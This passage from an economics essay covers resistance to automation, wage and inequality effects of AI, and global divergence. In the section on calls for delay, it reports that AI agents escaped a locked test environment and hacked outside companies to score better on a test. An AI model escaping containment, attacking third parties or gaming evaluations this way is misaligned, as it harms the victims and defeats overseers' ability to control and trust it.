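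In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the rest, probably because labourers could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, which left labourers with little to live on except wages. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because the soil method does not work well in the smaller samples.

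The labourers may have won more than the Luddites did. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and called the labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century. The working-paper version of Caprettini and Voth's study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where there were riots. This finding is weaker evidence than the rest because the abstract of the published article omits it. Even if it is right, the slowdown was regional, and Britain as a whole kept industrialising.

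### Why the British government backed the machines

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that rulers before the eighteenth century often restricted machines that replaced workers, because unemployed workers might riot and the rulers gained little from the machines. He argues that Britain escaped this "technology trap" once merchants and manufacturers had gained political influence and competition with other countries had made it risky to fall behind. In 1809 Parliament repealed old laws that cloth workers had been trying to enforce against new machinery, and three years later the government sent troops against the Luddites. Frey gives the troops a central place in his explanation of the Industrial Revolution.

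Frey thinks the workers' resistance was reasonable. For several decades wages rose much more slowly than output, and many people whose trades disappeared never recovered. The workers lost because they had no vote and the government was willing to use force.

The historian Jeff Horn supports part of this in *The Path Not Taken* (2006), which compares Britain with France. He argues that French workers' threats of violence were more believable after 1789, which made employers there more reluctant to mechanise. But repression cannot explain why people invented the machines or why the machines were profitable. Robert Allen argues instead that British firms had more to gain from replacing labour because wages were high and coal was cheap. The two accounts are compatible, since high wages would give employers a reason to buy machines and troops would let them keep using them. The Swing riots fit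 Frey's argument less well. The government sided with machine owners, as it had in 1812, but many farmers seem to have given up their machines anyway. Farm labour was cheap in winter, so returning to hand threshing cost a farmer much less than losing a barn to arson.

### Ports and licences

Organised groups can make automation expensive without breaking anything. Suppose an automated terminal would save its owner 20 million dollars a year, and a strike costs the owner 5 million a day. A four-day strike would cancel a year's savings, and the union can credibly threaten another one the next year. Breaking a machine costs the owner only the price of that machine, and the people who break it risk prison.

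About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts, stopped work for three days in October 2024. They went back after employers offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, but the two sides had not yet agreed on automation. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, said the savings from automating ports were not worth the harm to workers. The union and employers reached a deal in January 2025, and nearly 99 per cent of voting members approved it the next month. The contract, which runs until 2030, bars fully automated terminals. Employers can add some semi-automated cranes, but must also add jobs.

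The union could have asked for money instead. In 1960, a different dockworkers' union, on the west coast, accepted labour-saving equipment in return for a $29 million fund for pensions and guaranteed pay. Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson's deposed rulers, dockworkers can enforce such a promise as long as they can still close the port. But each new machine weakens their ability to do so, which gives a union good reason to prefer a ban.

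Licensing can protect a profession without strikes, because the state enforces it. With few exceptions, American states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law. In early 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI tell a defendant what to say in traffic court after its founder reported threats of prosecution from state bar officials. Lawyers may use AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, advises them to understand the tools, protect clients' secrets and check the output as far as the task requires. Under the opinion, lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they actually spend.

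These rules mostly decide who may sell legal work and do little to stop its automation. A law firm can draft a contract with AI in ten minutes, while a company without lawyers may break the law by offering the public the same service. The licence therefore protects lawyers' income better than it protects work for junior staff. It is also harder to defend than control of a port, because a client can ask a general-purpose chatbot for legal advice at home without any bar association knowing.

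### What voters have opposed so far

Americans are more worried about AI than they used to be. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup poll that spring, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Answering a poll requires no sacrifice, so these results do not show how many people would change their vote over AI or give up a service they use.

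Local fights over data centres are better evidence, because people go to meetings and councillors lose elections over them. The research project Data Center Watch found that between May 2024 and March 2025 local opposition blocked projects worth 18 billion dollars and delayed others worth 46 billion. In the second quarter of 2025 alone, it found that projects worth 98 billion dollars were blocked or delayed. Most opponents complain about electricity bills, water and noise, so they are not necessarily against automation. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a design that did not need the city's water for cooling.

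Some states have reserved particular tasks for people. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a doctor or other qualified professional, not just an algorithm, decide whether to refuse care as medically unnecessary. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000, although therapists may still use it for paperwork. Laws that protect jobs more openly have been harder to enact. California's legislature twice passed bills, backed by the Teamsters union, to require a trained person in heavy driverless lorries, but the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

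All this slows particular uses of AI. Sarma and colleagues list opposition from workers and the public among the reasons some experts expect AI to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later, even if the technology arrives soon.

### Protecting a position or reducing a danger

In 2026 some of the strongest calls for delay came from people who build AI. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

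The statement warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, it asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorses the request and thinks its mild wording helped it gain so many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objects that the wording hides how large the signatories believe the danger is.

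Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a law that would limit the speed of development and require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside the companies. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could block training or release. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

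David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. Audits costing 20 million dollars a year, for example, would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns 10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns 40 million. Sacks had already told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he would rather have companies slow down voluntarily and face lawsuits if their products cause harm.

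Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Meanwhile, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws had called on the companies to coordinate their pace among themselves, which is close to what Karpf opposes.

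Motives are a poor way to decide between these views, because people often have both kinds at once. The Nottinghamshire knitters wanted to protect their wages and probably also believed that cut-ups were bad stockings. How a rule works is a better guide. A rule that requires a worker on every crane, however safe the crane becomes, protects the worker's position, while one that requires the crane to pass a safety test can end the delay once the crane passes.

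By that standard, Amodei's proposals are mainly about danger. Sacks's objection is strongest against the audits, and much of it would disappear if the law exempted small developers and models with limited abilities. That exemption could leave out small models that anyone can download and modify, which also worry safety advocates. The waiting period is harder to call capture because it would hold back the leading companies directly. But a rule that slows everyone equally can also help the leader stay ahead, so Anthropic's interest and the public's may partly coincide. The rule would reduce the danger only if competitors had to obey it too, since a company that waits alone loses customers to rivals that carry on.

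So far the delays have been voluntary and short. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, and in September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen found that no new law had followed by early December.

### Has resistance ever caused lasting stagnation?

I know of no case in which workers, professions or voters alone permanently stopped a whole economy from growing. They have often pushed the technology elsewhere. In the late 1960s, British dockers refused to handle new container services at Tilbury, near London. Shipping companies turned to other ports, including Felixstowe, a small harbour outside the national system that protected dockers' jobs. Felixstowe is now Britain's largest container port. The London docks lost their work, and container shipping spread anyway. Marc Levinson tells this story in *The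 Box* (2006).

Voters have stopped a technology within one country. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against starting a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Other countries went on building reactors, but Austria still grew rich because it had other sources of electricity. A country that kept out AI altogether would probably lose more economically than Austria did, because AI has uses in most industries and some of those uses have few substitutes. People in that country would also see their neighbours benefit, which would make the ban harder to maintain.

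International pacing differs from a local ban because it is meant to leave developers no other country to move to. That could make it more effective than any local ban, but also more harmful if governments kept the rules after the danger had passed. The waiting period alone would slow progress without stopping it. If a company released a much stronger model every six months and used it at once to build the next, a 75-day wait would stretch the cycle to about eight and a half months, and ten years of progress would take about fourteen. A government power to block training has no built-in time limit, so its effect would depend on what developers had to prove before they could continue and who judged the proof.

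## Would people who live from wages share in the gains?

If workers can delay automation but seldom stop it, how it affects their pay matters a great deal. Britain mechanised first, and historians still disagree about how its workers fared.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that the figures largely supported this claim. Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46 per cent, while real wages (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

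Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new industries needed factories and machines, and their workers needed houses and towns. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money had to come from landlords, who saved about 14 per cent of their income, and capitalists, who saved about 20 per cent. Because capital was scarce, the profit rate rose from around 10 per cent to more than 20. Higher profits paid for more investment, and by the middle of the century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology. Wages then rose with output, because the machines still needed people to run them. When Allen simulated the period without population growth, the pause disappeared, since there were fewer new workers to equip.

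Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. Using Allen's method and price index, he estimates that output per worker rose by 39 per cent and real wages by 18 per cent. Two other wage series show increases of 35 and 46.5 per cent, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

Crafts's main objection to Allen's estimates is about prices. Living standards are measured by comparing wages with the price of what workers buy, such as bread, but measuring labour's share of national income requires comparing wages with the price of what workers make, which included cotton goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. On Crafts's figures, output per worker rose by 44 per cent between 1770 and 1840, while wages rose by 40 per cent relative to the price of output but only 27 per cent relative to the cost of living. Using output prices, labour's share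 rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4 per cent. Crafts finds that profits grew mostly at the expense of landlords.

On either account, living standards lagged behind output for decades, and the dispute is about whether capitalists gained at workers' expense. Averages also don't show what happened to workers whom machines replaced directly. Crafts notes that handloom weavers' earnings fell from 276 pence a week in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830. The later recovery in wages is only limited reassurance today, because it happened in an economy where adding machines increased the need for workers.

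### When automation outruns investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a similar race between automation and investment. In their model, tasks range from simple to complex, and machines become able to do more and more complex ones. One unit of capital does as much as one worker in any task that machines can do. Workers are scarce, and earn more than machines do, as long as

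K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

Investment supports wages, but automation eventually lowers them. With four units of capital per worker, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 80 per cent of tasks. Capital is then spread over so many tasks, and workers over so few, that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital. With nine units of capital per worker, this happens at 90 per cent.

The long-run result depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. In Korinek and Suh's main settings, capital can grow by up to 18 per cent a year, and their formulas then give:

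| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth of output | Growth of wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | Settles at a steady level |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | Settles at a steady level |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | Falls towards zero |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | Falls towards zero |
| 20% | 18% | 0% | Falls towards zero |

(Korinek and Suh write that labour's share rises to one in the third and fourth cases. This appears to be a slip, because wages in those cases grow more slowly than output.) No country has ever grown at 18 per cent a year for long, so the numbers are not forecasts. They do show that some automation helps workers, but too much too fast cancels the benefit.

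If machines eventually do everything, wages never regain the value they had when labor was scarce. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation over 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of harder tasks. In that case, wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up, much as in Allen's account of Britain.

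Two additions to the model change the outlook for wages. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even at the slow historical pace of automation, because investment cannot keep up. But people may want a human priest or judge even when a machine could do the job. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation becomes possible.

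### Paid what a replacement would cost

Full automation does not mean that human work becomes worthless. In Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, AI can do all work but needs computing power to do it, and that power has other uses. If replacing a bookkeeper for an hour takes computing power worth 20 dollars, the bookkeeper can still earn about 20 dollars an hour. When AI does every kind of work alongside people, total output is

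Y = A(Q + H)

Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to replace all workers. Labour's share of income is a half when the economy has 100 units, a tenth when it has 900, and 1 per cent when it has 9,900. Workers' total pay is the same each time. Some work may stay with people because it is not worth automating, but Restrepo shows that it pays less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace it, because otherwise firms would automate it.

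Restrepo also argues that workers' total pay would not fall below its level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. A competitive economy puts people where they add the most, so if they work outside such a zone, they must add at least as much there. Individual workers' pay can still fall. If computing power limits automation, wages adjust gradually. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a discovery can automate the last task that needed a particular skill, and pay for that skill drops at once.

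This can be consistent with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because workers in the two models start with different amounts of capital. Restrepo's workers begin with no computing power or other capital, so they need nothing from outside a zone without AGI. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with 4.6 units of capital each, which implies a wage of about 1.4. After the collapse the wage is 0.5, which is what a worker in the model would produce with no capital. Real workers depend on machines, land and energy, and people in a zone without AGI would have to outbid the AI economy for them, so the guarantee is weak for workers in rich countries today. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to make many of them more plentiful.

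Physical work may take longer to automate than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) considers an economy where physical tasks take ten million times as much computing power as office tasks. In its example, labour's share of income falls to a half after about 12 years and to zero only after about 92. If some essential physical task is impossible to automate, the share stays at a half. These results depend on rough guesses about how much computing power the tasks need, and on the assumption that physical work always accounts for half of output.

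In all these models, labour's share of output is distinct from the amount workers are paid. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If output quadruples and labour's share falls to 20 per cent, workers receive 80, a third more than before. If output only doubles, the same fall in their share leaves them with 40, a third less. A falling share therefore does not show that workers are getting poorer, although in both cases someone else receives most of the growth.

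### Why ownership would decide incomes

Most of the rest goes to owners of capital, and capital is distributed much less equally than wages. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues cite coefficients of about 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies, taken from Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

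If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people hold different mixes. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and ordinary houses don't help produce chips or robots. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent had no shares in 2022.

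Growiec and colleagues break inequality into its sources. In simplified form,

inequality = π_K²V_K + π_H²V_H + π_A²V_A + overlap

π_K, π_H and π_A are the shares of income that go to physical capital, human work and AI software. Each V measures how unequally people hold that source of income. The overlap is larger when the same people have a lot of several sources, as people with well-paid skills often also own shares.

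This example leaves out AI software and the overlap, and assumes that V is 1 for human work and 4 for capital. If labour's share is 60 per cent and capital's is 40, inequality is 0.36 × 1 + 0.16 × 4 = 1. If labour's share falls to 20 per cent, inequality rises to 2.6, and if it falls to zero, inequality is 4. Inequality rises only because more income comes from the more unequal source, even though nobody has become better at investing or lost any shares. The formula uses logarithms, which are undefined for zero, so it cannot include people who own nothing and probably understates the problem.

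Growiec and colleagues assume that inequality within each source of income stays constant. Trammell and Patel expect it to grow, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. If one family earns 8 per cent on its wealth and saves three quarters of that, while another earns 5 per cent and saves two fifths, the first fortune grows by 6 per cent a year and the second by 2. After fifty years, the ratio between them is nearly seven times as large. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that this has always driven inequality. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it, so accumulating more of it lowered its return and raised wages. If robots could work without people, this would no longer limit inequality.

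The best investments may also be closed to most people. Private firms, whose shares the public generally cannot buy, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. AI could reverse this trend by making it cheaper to pool small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that ordinary savers would ever match the returns of the rich.

### Income or capital for everyone

A universal basic income gives everyone the same payment, while universal basic capital gives everyone part-ownership of firms and thus a share of their profits. Growiec and colleagues compare the two in each of their stages of automation.

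Suppose one person in a group of ten owns all the capital, which earns 1,000 a year, and nobody else has any income. A 30 per cent tax on the owner's income, paid out equally, gives each of the ten people 30. Dividing 30 per cent of the shares equally gives them the same amount. If profits then triple, each person's shares pay 90, while a fixed basic income still pays 30. A government could tie the basic income to profits, but the owner would have a reason to lobby against that, to hide income or to move it abroad. Shared ownership leaves less to fight over each year because the wealth itself has already been transferred.

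That advantage depends on people being unable to sell their shares. Otherwise those who needed cash would sell, and ownership would become concentrated again. Someone also has to give up the shares. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues discuss would make large firms transfer part of their stock to a public fund, in proportion to their sales in the country, so that they could not avoid the transfer by moving their headquarters abroad. Basic income has at least been tested in trials, which mostly found little effect on how much people work, but no country has adopted it permanently.

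Neither policy can rely on taxing wages. If an economy produces 100 and wages are 60, a 30 per cent tax on wages raises 18. If output doubles while wages fall to 20, the same tax raises 6, and the government would need a rate of 90 per cent to raise 18 again. It would be taking that money from people who have little else to live on. The other taxes in the survey have different weaknesses:

| Tax on | While people still do some essential tasks | Under transformative AI |
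|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Reduces inequality at first | Raises little, because AI software is too plentiful to earn much |
| Capital, including chips and robots | Reduces inequality if everyone receives the money | Reaches nearly all income |
| Land and energy | Hard to avoid, but natural resources earn less than 5% of income | Works much like a tax on capital |
| Consumption | Discourages investment less, but takes more of a poor person's income | Misses output that goes into building more machines |

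Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and grows with capital income. They say less about whether owners of capital would accept these policies. Most of the policies would work better if countries coordinated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automated tasks for a different purpose, to slow excessive automation by firms.

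### Must labour's share fall to zero?

Trammell and Patel call a steep global tax on capital essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that they start from an extreme case, because labour's share of income would reach zero only if machines replaced people perfectly in everything or capital kept growing faster than labour income forever.

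The second route requires investment to stay profitable however much capital there already is. Savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 per cent after depreciation, and fast progress makes AI equipment lose value faster. Suppose a chip earns its owner 30 per cent of its price each year. If it loses 10 per cent of its value a year, it is a good investment, but if better chips make it lose 40 per cent a year, nobody will buy it. Investment could therefore level off with capital's share of income at 60 or 70 per cent.

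Albrecht also argues that while people still do essential work, a tax on capital lowers their pay by leaving them with fewer machines to work with. This is a serious objection to taxing capital heavily too early. It is weaker against universal basic capital, which can leave the return on new investment untaxed, although owners who expected further transfers would still invest less. It is also weaker if labour's share is already small, since there are then few wages left to protect.

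Even if the objection to a zero share is right, inequality could still rise substantially. If labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 30 and stayed there, capital's share would rise from 40 to 70, and inequality would roughly double in the simple example above. On the first route, Albrecht says that perfect replacement would make labour worthless, but in Restrepo's model people would still earn what it would cost to replace them.

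### Labour's share and first jobs since 2022

In the United States, labour's share of income in business outside farming was 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since Bureau of Labor Statistics records began in 1947. It was above 60 per cent around 2000. Most of the fall came before chatbots, and economists also blame the growth of a few dominant firms, the decline of unions and competition from imports. In Europe, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) found that doubling AI innovation in a region lowered labour's share there by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Their data go back to 2000, so much of that innovation was in older kinds of AI.

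The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were mostly in jobs where people use AI to do the work rather than to help them do it. Pay changed little, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners.

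The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and cutbacks at technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic could explain part of this. The researchers compared workers within the same firms, which controls for shocks that affect all of a firm's workers equally, but not for a firm's decision to stop training beginners for other reasons. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours.

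These studies cover 2025 or earlier, before AI could do a working day's worth of programming unaided. The surveys of executives in 2026 still found few effects on employment, but a firm that has stopped hiring graduates may report no effect if it hasn't laid anyone off. That loss would be easy to miss because the graduates were never on the payroll. Most of them are also too young to own much capital.

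## Would countries grow further apart?

A country can be in the same position as a worker who owns no capital. If machines abroad become able to do the work its people live on, it loses income, and its government has little power to tax the machines' owners. Something similar happened in the nineteenth century, when the countries that industrialised first grew much richer than the others, in what economic historians call the Great Divergence.

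### How the first machines divided the world

In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how much each part of the world had manufactured since 1750. Between 1830 and 1913, output rose more than tenfold in the developed countries and fell in the Third World. Nayyar (2013) notes in *When Asia Was Economic Superpower* that the share of Asia, Africa and Latin America in world manufacturing went from 60 per cent to 7.5 per cent over those years. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, a textbook, reprints Bairoch's estimates per person, which set Britain's level in 1900 at 100:

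| | 1750 | 1830 | 1880 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 25 | 87 | 115 |
| United States | 4 | 14 | 38 | 126 |
| Germany | 8 | 9 | 25 | 85 |
| Russia | 6 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| India | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

In 1750 China manufactured as much per person as Germany. By 1913 the United States manufactured roughly 40 times as much per person as China. These figures are rough, especially the small ones, but the divergence is too large to be a measurement error.

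Trade caused much of the gap that opened between countries as they industrialised at different times. *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007* (Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson, 2012) explains that the new techniques spread quickly from Britain to western Europe and North America. Cheaper shipping and railways then carried factory goods into countries that had previously made their own. Those countries gained in the short run by selling more raw materials at better prices, but they lost the industries through which they might have learned to grow faster. India's share of world industrial output fell from about a quarter in 1750 to 2 per cent in 1900, according to *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2005), which also examines local causes such as India's political fragmentation in the eighteenth century. Elsewhere,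 some rulers kept industry out because they feared losing power.

Western Europeans earned about 2.7 times as much as Africans in 1820 and more than five times as much in 1913. On Nayyar's figures, Asia's income per person fell from half the Western level in 1820 to a tenth in 1950. Industry did eventually spread, about a century after Britain's lead had become obvious. In a revised version of their paper, Bénétrix and colleagues find that less industrialised countries were catching up between 1920 and 1990, fastest from 1950 to 1973.

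### New machines arrive sooner but do less

A country can fall behind because a technology reaches it late, or because it makes little use of the technology once it has it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured both for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They started from the observation that the spread of a technology follows a similar curve everywhere. In simplified form, and after allowing for a country's income, the curve is

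log of use = a + bt + c · ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, the number of years before the country starts using the technology. The constants b and c are the same for every country. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, and a lower value of a moves it down. Comin and Mestieri calculate the intensity of use from a.

We can use the bend in the curve to distinguish late adoption from less intensive use. Suppose somebody invents a machine in 1900, and one country adopts it after 10 years and another after 50. In 1960 the last term is growing by c/50 a year in the early country and by c/10 in the late one, five times as fast. A steep curve that flattens quickly therefore indicates a recent start. If a gap remains after both curves have flattened, the country with the lower curve is using the machine less intensively.

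| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Average intensity, compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

(The averages cover all countries with usable data, including Western ones, so the rest of the world was further behind than they suggest.)

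The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption shortened everywhere, and faster outside the West, but the gap in how intensively countries used new technologies widened. On Comin and Mestieri's trend line, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55 per cent as intensively as Western ones, and a technology invented in 1983 only about 24 per cent as intensively. In their growth model, which includes both trends, the income gap between the two groups nearly tripled between 1820 and 2000, while the actual gap grew by a factor of 3.9. Lags explain half of the nineteenth-century divergence in the model, and intensity explains why the gap kept widening in the twentieth century. If intensity had stayed at its old level, the two groups' relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

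The finding about lags is more secure than the one about intensity. The year of invention accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in intensity outside the West, and the widest gaps in the table are for telephones and cars, not for computers or the internet. So the trend comes largely from comparing early machines such as spindles with all later technologies. Comin and Mestieri considered a single break around 1860, but found a steady decline fits slightly better. They also don't try to explain why poorer countries use technologies less, which a government would most need to know.

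### AI has arrived almost everywhere

With AI, the adoption lag has nearly disappeared, because anyone with a phone and a connection can try a chatbot soon after its release. *The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report from the United Nations Development Programme, counts 1.2 billion users after three years, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries. Since those countries have about five sixths of the world's people, a person there was still less than half as likely to use AI as someone in a rich country. At the extremes, two in three people use AI in some rich economies, compared with about one in twenty in many poor ones.

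The Council of Economic Advisers (2026), which advises the American president, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* that middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent, partly because they lack electricity.

User counts probably understate the gap, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as a programmer who runs twenty agents all day. Investment and computing capacity are better guides to heavy use, and both are far more concentrated. Private investors put 109 billion dollars into AI in the United States in 2024 and 9 billion in China, which came second. The American lead is smaller if government money is included, because the Chinese state was expected to spend about 56 billion in 2025. The Council puts the American share of the world's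 AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent in May 2025, but the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so the true share could be quite different.

The Council and UNDP use the same historical comparison for opposite purposes. The Council treats divergence as a race and quotes President Trump's promise that "America is going to win it". It measures success by investment, model quality and adoption, and generally ranks the United States first in all three. UNDP considers divergence a harm that governments can still prevent. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), UNDP's essay about the report, calls for countries to share computing centres and to train people before buying them technology. It cites the One Laptop per Child programme, which delivered computers to schools that lacked trained teachers or reliable connections, so many of them went unused.

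Both accounts leave something out. The essay describes "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800, which is hard to reconcile with the gap of 2.7 to one that Bénétrix and colleagues report for 1820. Europe's existing lead may have helped it to industrialise. The Council sets aside AI that could do everything people can, although being ahead would matter most in that case.

### Foreign machines and cheap labour

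A country can use AI heavily and still fall behind if other countries own the AI. Suppose a Kenyan company pays its support staff a total of $10,000 a month and replaces them with an American AI service that costs $4,000 a month. The company saves $6,000 a month, but Kenya as a whole gains only if the staff find other work worth more than $4,000 a month, because that much now leaves the country. When an American company does the same, its workers lose as much, but most of the $4,000 stays in the United States, where the government can tax and redistribute it.

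Universal basic capital therefore works best in countries that have the capital. Poorer countries would benefit if the shares each firm transferred were based on its local sales, though a country that bought little AI would receive little. Hosting data centres may not help much either. UNDP's essay warns that countries with fragile power systems could suffer the environmental harm from "data farms" and capture little of the value.

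The other danger is that cheap labour stops being an advantage. Japan, South Korea and China all moved people from farms into simple factory work, sold the products abroad, and used the earnings and experience to move into more advanced industries. Some countries now do this with services. If a support agent costs 20 dollars an hour in Ohio and 5 in Manila, an American firm has a good reason to hire in Manila. If AI does the same work for a dollar's worth of computing, nobody in either place can charge much more than a dollar for it. Pay for this work becomes more equal between the two countries, but their overall incomes move further apart because the Philippines loses a way to catch up.

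In slides for *The Next Great Divergence*, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific warns that automation of call centres and manufacturing threatens "traditional development ladders" (Schellekens, 2025). He names Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries that may lose jobs without the money to retrain people. Factories might also move back to rich countries. In a 2022 model by Cristian Alonso and colleagues, firms there gain more from robots because wages are higher, which draws investment to those countries.

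This danger is greatest for middle-income countries that sell office services. Countries where most people farm have few such jobs to lose. The slides also put AI's productivity gains at 3 to 5 per cent in finance and less than 1 per cent in agriculture, so at first the poorest countries may miss out on AI's benefits more than they are harmed by it. Factory work is safer for now, since AI is much better with text than with physical objects, but cheap, capable robots would change that.

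### Can downloadable models close the gap?

Nineteenth-century governments could slow the spread of machines. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, although other countries still obtained or copied it. Since 2022 the United States has similarly restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. But a trained model is a file, and some companies let anyone download theirs. The best of these open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest American models.

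Open models help poorer countries in two ways. A company in Nairobi or Hanoi can adapt one to its own language and records without asking its maker. And because many firms can run the same model, they have to compete on price, which leaves less profit to send abroad. The cost of AI output has been falling anyway, by at least ninefold a year according to the Council.

The same delay leaves a country further behind when AI progresses faster. The Council cites a Microsoft estimate from 2025 that only seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and that Israel, the last of the seven, was 11 months behind the United States. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every seven months, as in the Council's data, a country 11 months behind has models that can do tasks about a third as long as those the leading country's models can do. At the more recent pace of a doubling every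 3.6 months, the figure is about an eighth. The delay matters most in research and military uses, where being slightly better can decide the outcome, and hardly matters for work that AI already does well, such as bookkeeping or translation.

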